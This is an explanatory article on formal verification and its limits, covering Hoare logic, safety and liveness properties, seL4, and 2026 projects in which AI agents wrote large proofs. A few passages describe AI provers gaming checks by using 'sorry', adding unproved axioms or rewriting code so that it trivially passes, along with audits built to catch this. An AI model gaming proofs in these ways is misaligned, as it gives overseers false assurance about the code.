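# Formal verification of complex systems and its limits against harm from systems that work as designed

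## What a formal proof about a system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated specification in every case the model covers. The system may be a program, a chip or a communication protocol. The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others developed logics for reasoning about programs, but for decades it was little used outside research because the proofs took so much labour. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), operating system kernels, compilers, cryptography and access-control software were the few areas where it was adopted. AI models have since become good at writing proofs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026),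 Donaldson, a researcher who had largely left the field for software testing, expects that projects which once took enormous effort might soon be mainstream.

If formal proofs become common, more people will have to judge how much to rely on them. A proof shows mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification. The people affected by the system usually want to know other things, such as whether it will injure them or take money they don't owe.

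### Some cases and every case

Developers mostly gain confidence in software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. *CS5232*, a university course on formal methods (Sergey, 2023), gives the example of a sorting program that passes three such tests. It correctly sorts the list 3, 2, 5, an empty list, and a list of one number, but it fails on 2, 1, 2. Testers tend to miss cases like this one, in which a number is repeated.

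Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope is to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

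A proof in school algebra can cover infinitely many cases without testing each one. To show that the sum of any two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, and observes that their sum is 2(a + b).

### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every result in formal verification, when stated in full, has the form "under assumptions A, every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S".

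M is the formal model, the mathematical description of the program, machine or surroundings that the proof is about. A behaviour is one complete run of the model, a possibly endless sequence of states. Even a program needs a model, because its text alone does not determine what will happen when it runs. In *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) wrote the same factorial function in two programming languages and used each version to compute the factorial of 30 (30 × 29 × 28 and so on down to 1). The Haskell version printed the right answer, which has 33 digits. The OCaml version printed 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and the product had wrapped round. A proof that this function computes factorials can be valid in a model with unlimited integers, but it does not apply to the OCaml version.

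The strength of the specification, S, varies widely. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" may mean only that a program never divides by zero, or that everything it does matches a full description of its intended behaviour. Paulson, in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, identifies several separate properties even in sorting, which is about as simple as computing gets. The output should be in order and contain the same items as the input. Perhaps equal items should also keep their original sequence, and in practice there will be limits on time and memory. An engineer proves these properties one at a time and may stop at any point. If the specification includes only the first property, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

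A stands for the proof's assumptions, such as that the processor executes instructions as the manual describes or that a sensor's error stays within some bound. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of 104 papers on systems that join software to physical machinery, found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. The most common kind concerned whether the model's simplifications were sound. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with one of the best-known proofs, list their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Such assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything a guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish. When an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the actual system.

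### A withdrawal that never overdraws

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed attaching two statements to a piece of program: a precondition, which holds before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. The three parts together are now known as a Hoare triple, and most authors put the two statements in curly brackets. Here is one for a bank that must never let an account fall below zero:

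```
{ balance ≥ 0 }
if amount ≤ balance then balance := balance − amount
{ balance ≥ 0 }
```

The sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left. If the customer asks for more than the account holds, the program does nothing.

The proof works backwards from the last line. By Hoare's axiom of assignment, whatever must be true of a variable after an assignment must first be true of the expression assigned to it. Substituting "balance − amount" for "balance" in the postcondition, balance ≥ 0, gives balance − amount ≥ 0, which must hold just before the subtraction. When the bank pays out, the program has already checked that amount ≤ balance, which implies this condition by arithmetic. That check is enough by Hoare's rule of consequence, under which any statement that implies a sufficient precondition is also sufficient. Otherwise, the program changes nothing, so a balance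 that was not negative before is not negative now. The proof doesn't depend on any particular sum of money, so it covers all of them.

The proof is complete, but it covers much less than a bank would want. A program that does nothing satisfies the same triple, as does one that sets every balance to zero. The specification also allows a customer to withdraw minus 100 pounds, which passes the check and adds 100 pounds to the account. Nor does it tie the variable to a person. If the cash machine reads one customer's card but loads another customer's account, the program still meets its specification when it debits the wrong account, as long as it keeps that balance from going negative.

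A longer specification can fix some of this by requiring that the amount be positive, that the new balance equal the old balance minus the amount, and that all other accounts stay unchanged. Specifying who is standing at the cash machine is harder, because that is a fact about the outside world that no variable in the program records.

The proof also relies on A and M in ways that are easy to overlook. It treats the balance as an ordinary whole number. On a machine whose integers run from −128 to 127 and then wrap round, withdrawing −100 from a balance of 100 gives a new balance of −56. Hoare described three ways a computer might handle numbers that grow too large, and pointed out that a proof relying on one of them applies only to machines that share it. The proof also assumes that the program is the only one running. If two withdrawals of 60 from an account of 100 both pass the check before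 either subtraction happens, the account ends at −20.

### Never, eventually, and comparisons between runs

A Hoare triple is also limited to runs that finish. Hoare's own example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y until the remainder is smaller than y. If y is zero, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds because the program never produces a result that could be wrong.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives precise definitions of the two kinds of property involved here. A safety property states that a given bad event never happens. The term has little to do with safety in the everyday sense; "the program never prints the letter q" is a safety property. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property states that a given good event eventually happens, for instance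 that the program stops or that every request gets an answer. No finite part of a run can refute it, because the good event may still happen. Liveness is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a cash machine that takes a thousand years to answer a request still satisfies the property that every request gets an answer. Adding a thirty-second deadline makes this a safety property, with thirty seconds of silence as the bad event.

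Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness in Hoare's setting, for example, combines the safety property "if the program stops, its answer is right" with the liveness property "the program stops". Engineers generally need both, because the easiest way for a system to avoid every bad event is to do nothing.

Some requirements do not fit this scheme, because one run on its own can neither meet nor break them. Suppose a login server prints the number 7. Whether that leaks the password depends on what the server would have printed had the password been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, coined the name in their title for properties of this sort, which belong to the whole set of a system's runs. The average response time over all runs is another of their examples. In the notation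 that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys, "no secret affects public output" becomes a statement about two runs, π and π′:

```
∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)
```

Here l is the public input, o is the public output, and G means "at every moment". Any two runs that begin with the same public input must show the same public output throughout. The secret does not occur in the formula, so the outputs must agree however the secret differs between the runs. For a hyperproperty, the general form of a guarantee changes slightly, because S is now satisfied by the set of M's behaviours as a whole.

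Programmers often start from a loose description of a system and narrow it down, a process known as refinement. Refinement preserves any safety or liveness property of single runs, but it may not preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If an engineer refines the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, every run of the new system was already a possible run of the old one, but the output now reveals the secret.

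### Four ways of getting a guarantee

The main families of methods differ in how they divide the labour between the user and the machine.

In interactive theorem proving, the user supplies the model, the specification and the argument. The user writes the argument in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes the process in Rocq, where the user starts with the theorem as a goal and breaks it into smaller goals, often proving auxiliary lemmas and backtracking when an approach fails. When no goals remain, the user has a proof term, a full record of the argument that serves as its certificate. The method can express arguments of any complexity, but according to Donaldson it is limited by how elaborate the argument must be and how much time the user has.

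In model checking, the user supplies a model, usually with finitely many states, and a property, but doesn't have to write a proof. The software explores the states the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that violates it. As a student, Donaldson described a protocol in a notation close to source code, fed it to a model checker called SPIN, and immediately got back a run that violated the specification. Such a counterexample reveals a mistake in either the protocol or the specification, and the user has to work out which. The number of states limits the method, because ten components with ten states each can form ten billion combinations.

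Tools built on automated solvers, such as Dafny and Verus, take a program that the user has annotated with preconditions and postconditions. For loops, the user also writes an invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. The tool translates the program and its annotations into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to a solver. For the withdrawal, the solver would look for numbers that make amount ≤ balance true and balance − amount ≥ 0 false, prove that none exist, and report success. When a proof attempt fails, according to Donaldson, the user gets little guidance about what to change.

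Abstract interpretation requires the least work from the user, who supplies the program and chooses which errors to look for. No software can answer every question about every possible run of every program, so the analyser uses a coarser description that is certain to include all the real runs and may include impossible ones. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts this superset with the subset of runs examined in testing. If the superset contains no error, the user has a proof. If it does contain one, the alarm may be false. For example, suppose an analyser tracks only the range of each variable, and balance and amount in a correct withdrawal program both lie between 0 and 1,000. After the subtraction, it can conclude only that the balance lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so it raises a false alarm. A finer description that also recorded that amount ≤ balance would avoid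 this but require more computation.

### The right specification, and where harm comes from

All four methods are forms of verification, which compare a system with its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. According to Sergey's lectures, someone must translate what people want into a formal specification, and the implementation into a formal model, before any proof can begin. Either translation can go wrong, for instance by ignoring that memory can run short or by treating a delay as zero.

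No proof can fully certify those translations, since one side of each lies outside mathematics, but proofs can make them easier to judge. The seL4 team proved that its long specification implies two short statements: nobody can change data without permission, and nobody can read data without permission. A sceptical reader can consider those statements without mastering the rest of the specification. Somebody still has to decide whether they are what the users need. The seL4 developers caution that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Paulson argues that the purpose of testing verified code is to test the model.

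The requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. For the bank, it might be that customers pay for the cash they took and for nobody else's. A program can only change variables, so meeting the specification achieves the requirement only if certain statements about the system's surroundings, called domain assumptions, are true. One is that whoever types the PIN is the account holder, and another is that the dispenser counts its notes correctly.

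Harm can enter at three points along this chain. First, the program may depart from its specification, as when a programmer leaves out the check and the balance goes negative. Verification rules out this ordinary kind of bug for whatever S covers, as long as A holds. Second, the specification may miss the requirement, as when the withdrawal program meets its specification but charges the wrong person. Third, the requirement may itself be harmful. If the bank decides to charge thirty pounds for every withdrawal it refuses, the people who pay will mostly be those with the least money, even if the programmers implement the decision correctly.

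It can be hard to tell from outside whether a harm came from an error in a program or in its specification. Bernardi and colleagues recount a British case that came to light in 2018, in which women had not received invitations to a final routine breast screening. By one estimate, between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. The health secretary blamed a "computer algorithm failure". Some women had been getting screening offers up to their 70th birthday when the cut-off should have been the 71st, and Bernardi and colleagues hint that a programmer wrote < where ≤ belonged. An attempt to prove the program correct would have failed at that point if the specification gave the 71st birthday, but the program met its specification if that gave the 70th.

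A system works as designed when it does what its specification or its designers' stated rule requires. The withdrawal program works as designed even when it charges the wrong customer, and so does the program that collects the refusal fee. The fee is an example of a norm, a rule about what ought to be done or who is owed what. A proof that the program charges the fee exactly when the bank refuses a withdrawal would have the same steps whether the fee was three pounds or three hundred, because the amount is a constant in S and the proof doesn't depend on whether anyone ought to pay it.

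## How proofs are built and what they cost

A computer can routinely check a finished proof by confirming that each step follows from the ones before it. Finding a proof is much harder, because no general method works for every program, and even where a method exists, there may be too many cases for any machine to get through. In 2026 AI agents took over much of the work, and three results from that autumn give an idea of what they can do and how much it costs.

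### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell correctly whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953 to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no procedure can always work out whether a given program has it.

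No tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever leave a bank balance negative. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in a separate part of memory and then sets the balance to −1. The new program leaves a negative balance exactly when P stops, so we could use the tool to determine whether P stops. Turing proved that nothing can do that for every P.

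The theorem rules out a single procedure that is fully automatic, is always right, always finishes and works on every program. Engineers can still verify programs if they give up one of these requirements. Abstract interpretation is automatic and always finishes, but it raises false alarms. A proof assistant needs a person to supply the argument. Other tools accept only restricted kinds of program.

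The theorem also doesn't put any particular program beyond proof. Logicians have constructed programs whose behaviour the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle, but they built them for that purpose. Programmers can instead write code that is easy to reason about. For example, it is easy to prove that a loop stops if it runs exactly ten times, but it may be hard if the loop runs until some pattern turns up in the data.

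Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because the computer's memory is finite and a tool could in principle examine every state the machine can be in. In practice there are too many states to examine, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### State explosion

Model checkers examine states one after another, which becomes impractical even for small systems. Eight processes with ten states each have 10^8 combinations, which a tool that examines a million states a second can check in under two minutes. Sixteen such processes have 10^16 combinations, and the same tool would need more than 300 years. Researchers call this growth state explosion. The order of events adds to the difficulty, since two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a bug may appear in only one of them.

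Engineers can work around state explosion in several ways, each with its own drawbacks. One is symbolic search, which handles sets of states instead of single states. For example, if balances are non-negative whole numbers, the formula "balance < 1,000" represents a thousand states, and the tool computes every state that can come next from any of them. In 1990 researchers used this technique on systems with more than 10^20 states. It works well as long as the formulas stay short, but for some circuits, such as multipliers, the usual encodings themselves grow exponentially.

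A bounded search checks every run up to a chosen number of steps. It is good at finding bugs, since many of them appear early in a run. But if a counter overflows on the 256th withdrawal, a search that stops after 100 withdrawals will report no error.

Abstraction merges states that seem alike. If an engineer describes each of the eight processes only as "waiting" or "working", the original hundred million combinations shrink to 256. As in abstract interpretation, this can cause false alarms. The coarser model may include a state where two processes work on the same record at once, even though that never happens in the real system. The engineer then adds back some of the detail, which makes the model larger, and tries again.

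A human-guided proof does not list states at all. It can cover any number of processes, just as the school proof about even numbers covers every even number. Building such a proof takes labour, much of which goes into finding invariants.

Suppose a bank's program repeatedly adds interest to an account with the instruction balance := balance + interest, and the bank wants to prove that the balance never goes below zero. It is not enough to assume that the balance is not negative before each step, because a balance of 0 and interest of −5 would give a negative result. The program may never set the interest below zero, but the proof has to establish that too. The invariant, the property proved to hold before and after every step, therefore becomes "neither the balance nor the interest is negative". In an operating system, one such addition to the invariant may require another, across hundreds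 of data structures.

AI agents have cut the cost of model checking too. In *Specula* (2026), agents modeled 48 existing systems in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and ran a model checker on the models. The median system took 3.69 hours and $57 of AI usage, whereas experts might have spent months on the specification alone. Most of the money went to writing the models and instrumenting the code. Cost depended more on a system's complexity than on its size, as one would expect if state explosion is the main obstacle.

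### Twenty person-years for seL4

The best-known example of how much work a hand-built proof takes is seL4, a microkernel whose developers in Australia completed its proof in 2009. A microkernel is an operating system kernel kept small by leaving services such as file storage to ordinary programs. seL4 consisted of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and its proof took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

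The team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows. One proof showed that a detailed design, derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, conforms to an abstract specification of what each kernel call does. Another showed that the C code conforms to the design. Together, the proofs imply, among other things, that the C code never follows an invalid pointer and that every kernel call finishes. The 2009 work assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct.

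Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, report that the kernel took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. That comes to about four working hours per line of C. Nearly half of the twenty years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the developers estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take about six. Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code that testing and use in student projects had missed.

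These figures are for code written with the proof in mind. The seL4 programmers avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as function pointers. The kernel ran on one processor core, mostly with interrupts switched off, so almost nothing could interrupt an operation. An engineer verifying an existing kernel could not assume that it followed these restrictions. The proof also had to be maintained, since a change to the code could break invariants that many other parts relied on.

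### How an agent writes a proof

By 2026 most large proofs came out of a loop in which an AI agent writes a proof, a proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and the agent tries again. A very small case is the withdrawal program from the previous section, whose main step looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Int)
    (start : 0 ≤ balance) (enough : amount ≤ balance) :
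    0 ≤ balance - amount := by
  exact start
```

Everything before "by" is the theorem. It has two hypotheses, "start" and "enough", and the conclusion that the new balance is not negative. A person would normally write this part, or at least approve it. The last line is the agent's proof, which is wrong because it cites the fact that the old balance was not negative, when the goal concerns the new one. Lean rejects the proof and prints the statement it received next to the one it needed. The agent reads the message and replaces the last line with "omega", a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Lean accepts that, and the loop ends.

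Proofs about real systems are built the same way but take many more rounds, and the agent splits goals and backtracks much as a human user would. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes many agents working in parallel, each with its own copy of the project. Each agent edits files, has the proof assistant check them, and merges its changes with the others'. The agents also share notes, including a record of failed approaches to avoid.

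This arrangement suits language models because their mistakes do little damage. If a model invents a false lemma, it can't prove the lemma. The attempt costs money but doesn't produce a false theorem, so nobody has to read the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also check the intermediate specifications less carefully, because Rocq would have rejected the final proof if two specifications had conflicted.

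People still have to read the theorem and the model, and watch for shortcuts. An agent can use Lean's keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore have the project's automatic checks list every axiom on which the final theorem depends. An agent that is allowed to edit the program itself could also cheat by replacing a difficult function with one that does nothing.

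The cost of a proof depends heavily on how the agent's loop is organised. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compared four agents, all using the same language model, on one problem. The cheapest proved it for $2.36. Two others found much the same proof for $8.67 and $10.74, and most of the difference came from resending the whole growing session record to the model at every step. The fourth spent $5.48, mostly on reasoning, and never completed a proof.

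For larger pieces of code, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports an average cost of a few dollars per line. In that project, agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic programs written in Rust. This is far less than seL4's four hours of work per line, but the comparison is rough because an operating system kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic code, and the few dollars do not appear to include the cost of the experts who planned the work.

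### The xv6 kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried the method on a whole operating system kernel, that of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It is smaller than seL4 but in some ways harder to verify, because it runs on several processor cores at once, allows interrupts while the kernel is working, and includes a file system that has to survive power cuts. Although xv6 wasn't designed for verification, they verified it as it stood, apart from fixing bugs and making a few minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe debugging code.

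They proved their theorem about the compiled kernel, the bytes that the processor runs, so they did not have to trust the compiler. For the processor they used the official formal description of RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, and added their own models of memory, devices and power failures. Because they were verifying compiled code, they also had to prove the compiler's optimizations correct. For example, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 in xv6 with a shift and a multiplication by a 19-digit number. This gives the right answer only because the number being divided is always a multiple of 360, which the proof also establishes.

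Concurrency would normally bring back state explosion, because any core can act between any two steps of another. The researchers handled this with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof tracks which core or lock owns each piece of memory. Suppose several cores share a counter protected by a lock. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that takes the lock also takes ownership of the counter, and must give it back when it releases the lock. No other core can touch the counter in the meantime, so a proof of the function that increments it can take the steps one at a time, as if nothing else were running. A general theorem, proved once, guarantees that functions proved this way remain correct in every interleaving.

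The final theorem concerns what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can only output "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that must still be there after a reboot. The researchers note that if a user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem guarantees nothing about later output, though the kernel's own data stays intact.

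The proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, although part of it covers the user programs. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C. Length matters less when agents write the proof, but checking still takes time, and the researchers had to watch for proofs that slowed every later attempt.

The whole effort, including the development of the logical framework, took two researchers 102 days, or at most a little over half a person-year. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, as well as one in the official RISC-V description and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean.

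The researchers did much of the thinking themselves. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper, and they found that agents were "not at all good at" introducing suitable abstractions. When the agents verified the file system, they reasoned directly about the contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile. The proofs became much simpler after the researchers made the agents introduce the notions of a file record, a directory and a directory tree.

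Some of the difficulty came from facts about the machine that no one had considered. The proof that user programs can't harm the kernel at first assumed that a core running such a program is awake, but RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put the core to sleep. This is harmless, because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but the researchers had to weaken that invariant to complete the proof.

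The theorem covers only safety properties. It restricts what the system may print but does not require any output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator and confirmed that it responds, which shows that the theorem is not empty but does not prove that every process keeps making progress. The seL4 proof went further by showing that every kernel call finishes. The xv6 proof also leaves out non-interference, the hyperproperty that one process cannot learn another's secrets.

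### OSS-Verify and 123 libraries

Verifying one kernel in 102 days is still a research project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported an attempt to produce proofs on a scale closer to mass production. The AI company worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on OSS-Verify, a system that tries to prove properties of existing open-source libraries without requiring specifications from their developers.

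OSS-Verify gets its specifications from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that uses input bytes to call the library in a set way. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses continuously. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. OSS-Verify tries to prove that none of them makes the harness crash.

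Lim and colleagues, fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, describe how OSS-Verify works. It compiles the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program, with extra checks that turn silent memory errors into visible crashes. It then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem mechanically. The theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds. Anthropic's model Claude writes the proof, and Rocq checks it. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, and the theorem covers those tests too. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the input.

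When Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false and so cannot be proved. Claude then repairs the library, the system generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and the loop continues. This gives Claude an incentive to rewrite the program so that it trivially cannot crash. The developers therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged all repairs for audit.

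The system produced proofs for 239 entry points, each the starting function of one harness, in 123 libraries. It also found hundreds of bugs. Fuzzing would probably have missed some of them, because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That program needed about 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with more than 180 for xv6. Concurrency probably explains much of the difference, since the OSS-Verify programs do one thing at a time.

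Each proof covers only the calls that its harness makes. It does not cover inputs above a set limit, although developers can raise the limit and repeat the proof. The theorem applies only to single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their libraries built in, while most desktop computers and servers run on other processors and many programs use several threads. Lim and colleagues say the approach still needs more efficient proof generation and ways to reuse proofs when several libraries share the same code.

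The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof a week after Anthropic's announcement. It covers the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V instructions. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with guidance from human experts.

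### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A program can run without crashing and still reveal its users' secrets. In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied its agents to this kind of security property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, which verified the main cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to the level of machine instructions. Proofs about a protocol's design do not cover those instructions, so they can miss coding errors that make a sound design insecure.

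According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a compiled harness that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages between them. It does not cover the Signal app or all of Signal's software library. The proof also assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can decrypt a message or forge a signature without the right key. It can therefore rule out errors in how the program uses its ciphers, but not mathematical weaknesses in the ciphers themselves.

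Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents produced the proofs. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the work took four weeks and that, according to DeepMind, similar tasks had previously taken expert teams years. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof's length at more than three million lines of Lean, Schock at more than six million, and EconoTimes at about 6.5 million. The higher figures may include files that the developers did not count as proof.

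DeepMind also tested whether the specification was strong enough to expose real errors. The researchers put two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the agent had stopped too early. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test can't show whether the specification would catch a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

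Schock adds that people had to review only about one per cent of the code. If this refers to the Lean files, that is at least 30,000 lines, more than three times the length of the C code in seL4. The proof assistant cannot replace this review, because those lines determine what the theorem means.

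## Whether the specification says what was meant

The lines that people still have to review can be wrong in ways that no proof assistant can detect. The simplest case is the sorting specification from the first section, which required only ordered output and so let through a program that always returns an empty list. A second clause rules that program out:

```
for all positions i < j:  output[i] ≤ output[j]
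for every value v:        v occurs in output as often as in input
```

The second clause must require each value to occur the same number of times in both lists. If it required only that the same values occur in both, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and still satisfy it.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) work with 182 small programs that the verifier Dafny accepts even though their formal contracts do not match their English descriptions. One method is supposed to remove the first item of an array, but its contract requires the output to be everything except the last item, so a program that removes the last item satisfies the contract.

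### Two reads of 40 bytes

An experienced engineer would spot the gap in the sorting specification. Gaps are harder to see in specifications written for another purpose, such as the fuzz harnesses that OSS-Verify turns into theorems. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show what a proof about such a harness can miss.

The library lets a program read a block of data in pieces. Opening the block creates a handle, which records the block's length (its capacity) and the current position, at first 0. Each read copies some bytes into a buffer that the caller supplies, and moves the position forward. In simplified form, the read function is:

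```
read(handle, buffer, len):
    if position ≥ capacity: return 0
    if len > capacity: len := capacity
    copy len bytes, starting at position, into buffer
    position := position + len
```

The third line should limit the request to the bytes that remain (capacity − position), but it uses the whole capacity. The library's fuzz harness opens a handle, asks once for 64 bytes, and closes the handle. During that single read the position is 0, so the number of remaining bytes equals the capacity and the error has no effect. The theorem that this harness never crashes is true for every input, and OSS-Verify could prove it.

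Suppose a program reads a 64-byte block in pieces of 40 bytes, as the library allows. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves the position to 40. On the second read, the function continues because 40 is less than the capacity, and it doesn't shorten the request because the requested 40 bytes are fewer than 64. It copies bytes 40 to 79, although the data ends at byte 63. The last 16 bytes come from whatever lies next in memory.

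The harness misses this because it fixes both the order of the calls and their context. Real programs may read many times, or close a handle and open another. They may also read any length that fits their buffer, from whatever position earlier reads left. Both restrictions matter here, because a second 64-byte read would expose the error in a 100-byte block but not in a 64-byte one, where the first read already reaches the end.

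Lim and colleagues propose what they call a verification harness, which decodes its input bytes into a sequence of calls and makes only the legal ones. In their example, each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and an argument. A variable records whether a handle is open, and if the input calls for a read when nothing is open, the harness skips it. A harness that called the functions in random order could read from a closed handle and crash through its own fault, so the theorem would be false even for a perfect library. The contents of the block stay unrestricted, because the library is supposed to cope with malformed data. A proof that this harness never fails, whatever its input, therefore covers every program that follows the library's rules. No such proof exists for the faulty library, and trying to find one would lead to the bug.

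An AI agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation. It uses temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events, to write the rules about order. People then review the finished harness. Lim and colleagues produced harnesses for 29 libraries that OSS-Verify had covered. On average, the old fuzz harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones called 89.3%. They left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness of that size.

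A verification harness is itself a specification, and it can have gaps too. The new harness in the example computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so the length is between 0 and 63. It therefore never makes a 64-byte read, which is legal and is the only read that the original fuzz harness makes. It also never opens a block of more than 255 bytes. A proof about the new harness would cover far more than the original harness does, but not quite every legal program.

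A proof about a verification harness would also be much harder to find than one about a fuzz harness. A proof about a fuzz harness can follow one fixed path from a freshly initialised library, but a verification harness loops any number of times, and the position carries over from each call to the next. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds after every legal sequence of calls, and has to show that each function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the capacity, and the faulty line violates it. In real libraries, such invariants involve linked structures in memory and buffers that pass from one owner to another, and the proof has to handle all of this in machine code. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as open challenges, and fuzzing with them has already found new bugs.

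### Kinds of fault

Some mistakes in a specification come to light as soon as somebody attempts the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed, but nobody will ever prove it, so the mistake can't do much harm, unlike one that makes a theorem easier to prove.

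A specification may be too weak, like the first one for sorting. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must find the leftmost place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A careless postcondition requires only that the number occur at the place returned. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3, counting from 0, when the right answer is 1. A precondition that is too strict also weakens the specification. If it requires every item to be larger than the one before, the guarantee doesn't apply to this list, and a verified program may do anything with it.

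A vacuous specification holds whatever the system does. By the extreme value theorem of calculus, a continuous function f on certain sets has a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean version that swaps two phrases, so that for every y there is an x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). This is true of any function, since one can choose x = y. A property of software can also be vacuous because the model never reaches the situation it describes. For example, "Every refused withdrawal leaves the balance unchanged" is trivially true in a model where no customer ever tries to withdraw too much.

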